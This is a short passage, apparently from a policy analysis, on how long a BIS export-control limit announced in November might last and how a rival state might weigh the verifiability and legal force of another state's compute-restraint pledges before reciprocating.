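**How long will the limit last, and how much warning will there be if it ends?** BIS can change the November rule without asking any other government, and it may do so soon because the comment period is still open.

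A rival should not simply count how many of these tests a state passes, because they don't all bear on the same promise. A legal duty and a good record of correction are evidence that a state makes its firms try to comply. But if the rival needs the limit to hold, these can't make up for missing evidence or an inspector who isn't independent. If a pledge is legally binding but nobody outside the country can check it, a rival could still respond with restraint that it can reverse quickly, such as delaying a large training run by a few months, but it would be unwise to give up a data centre in return.
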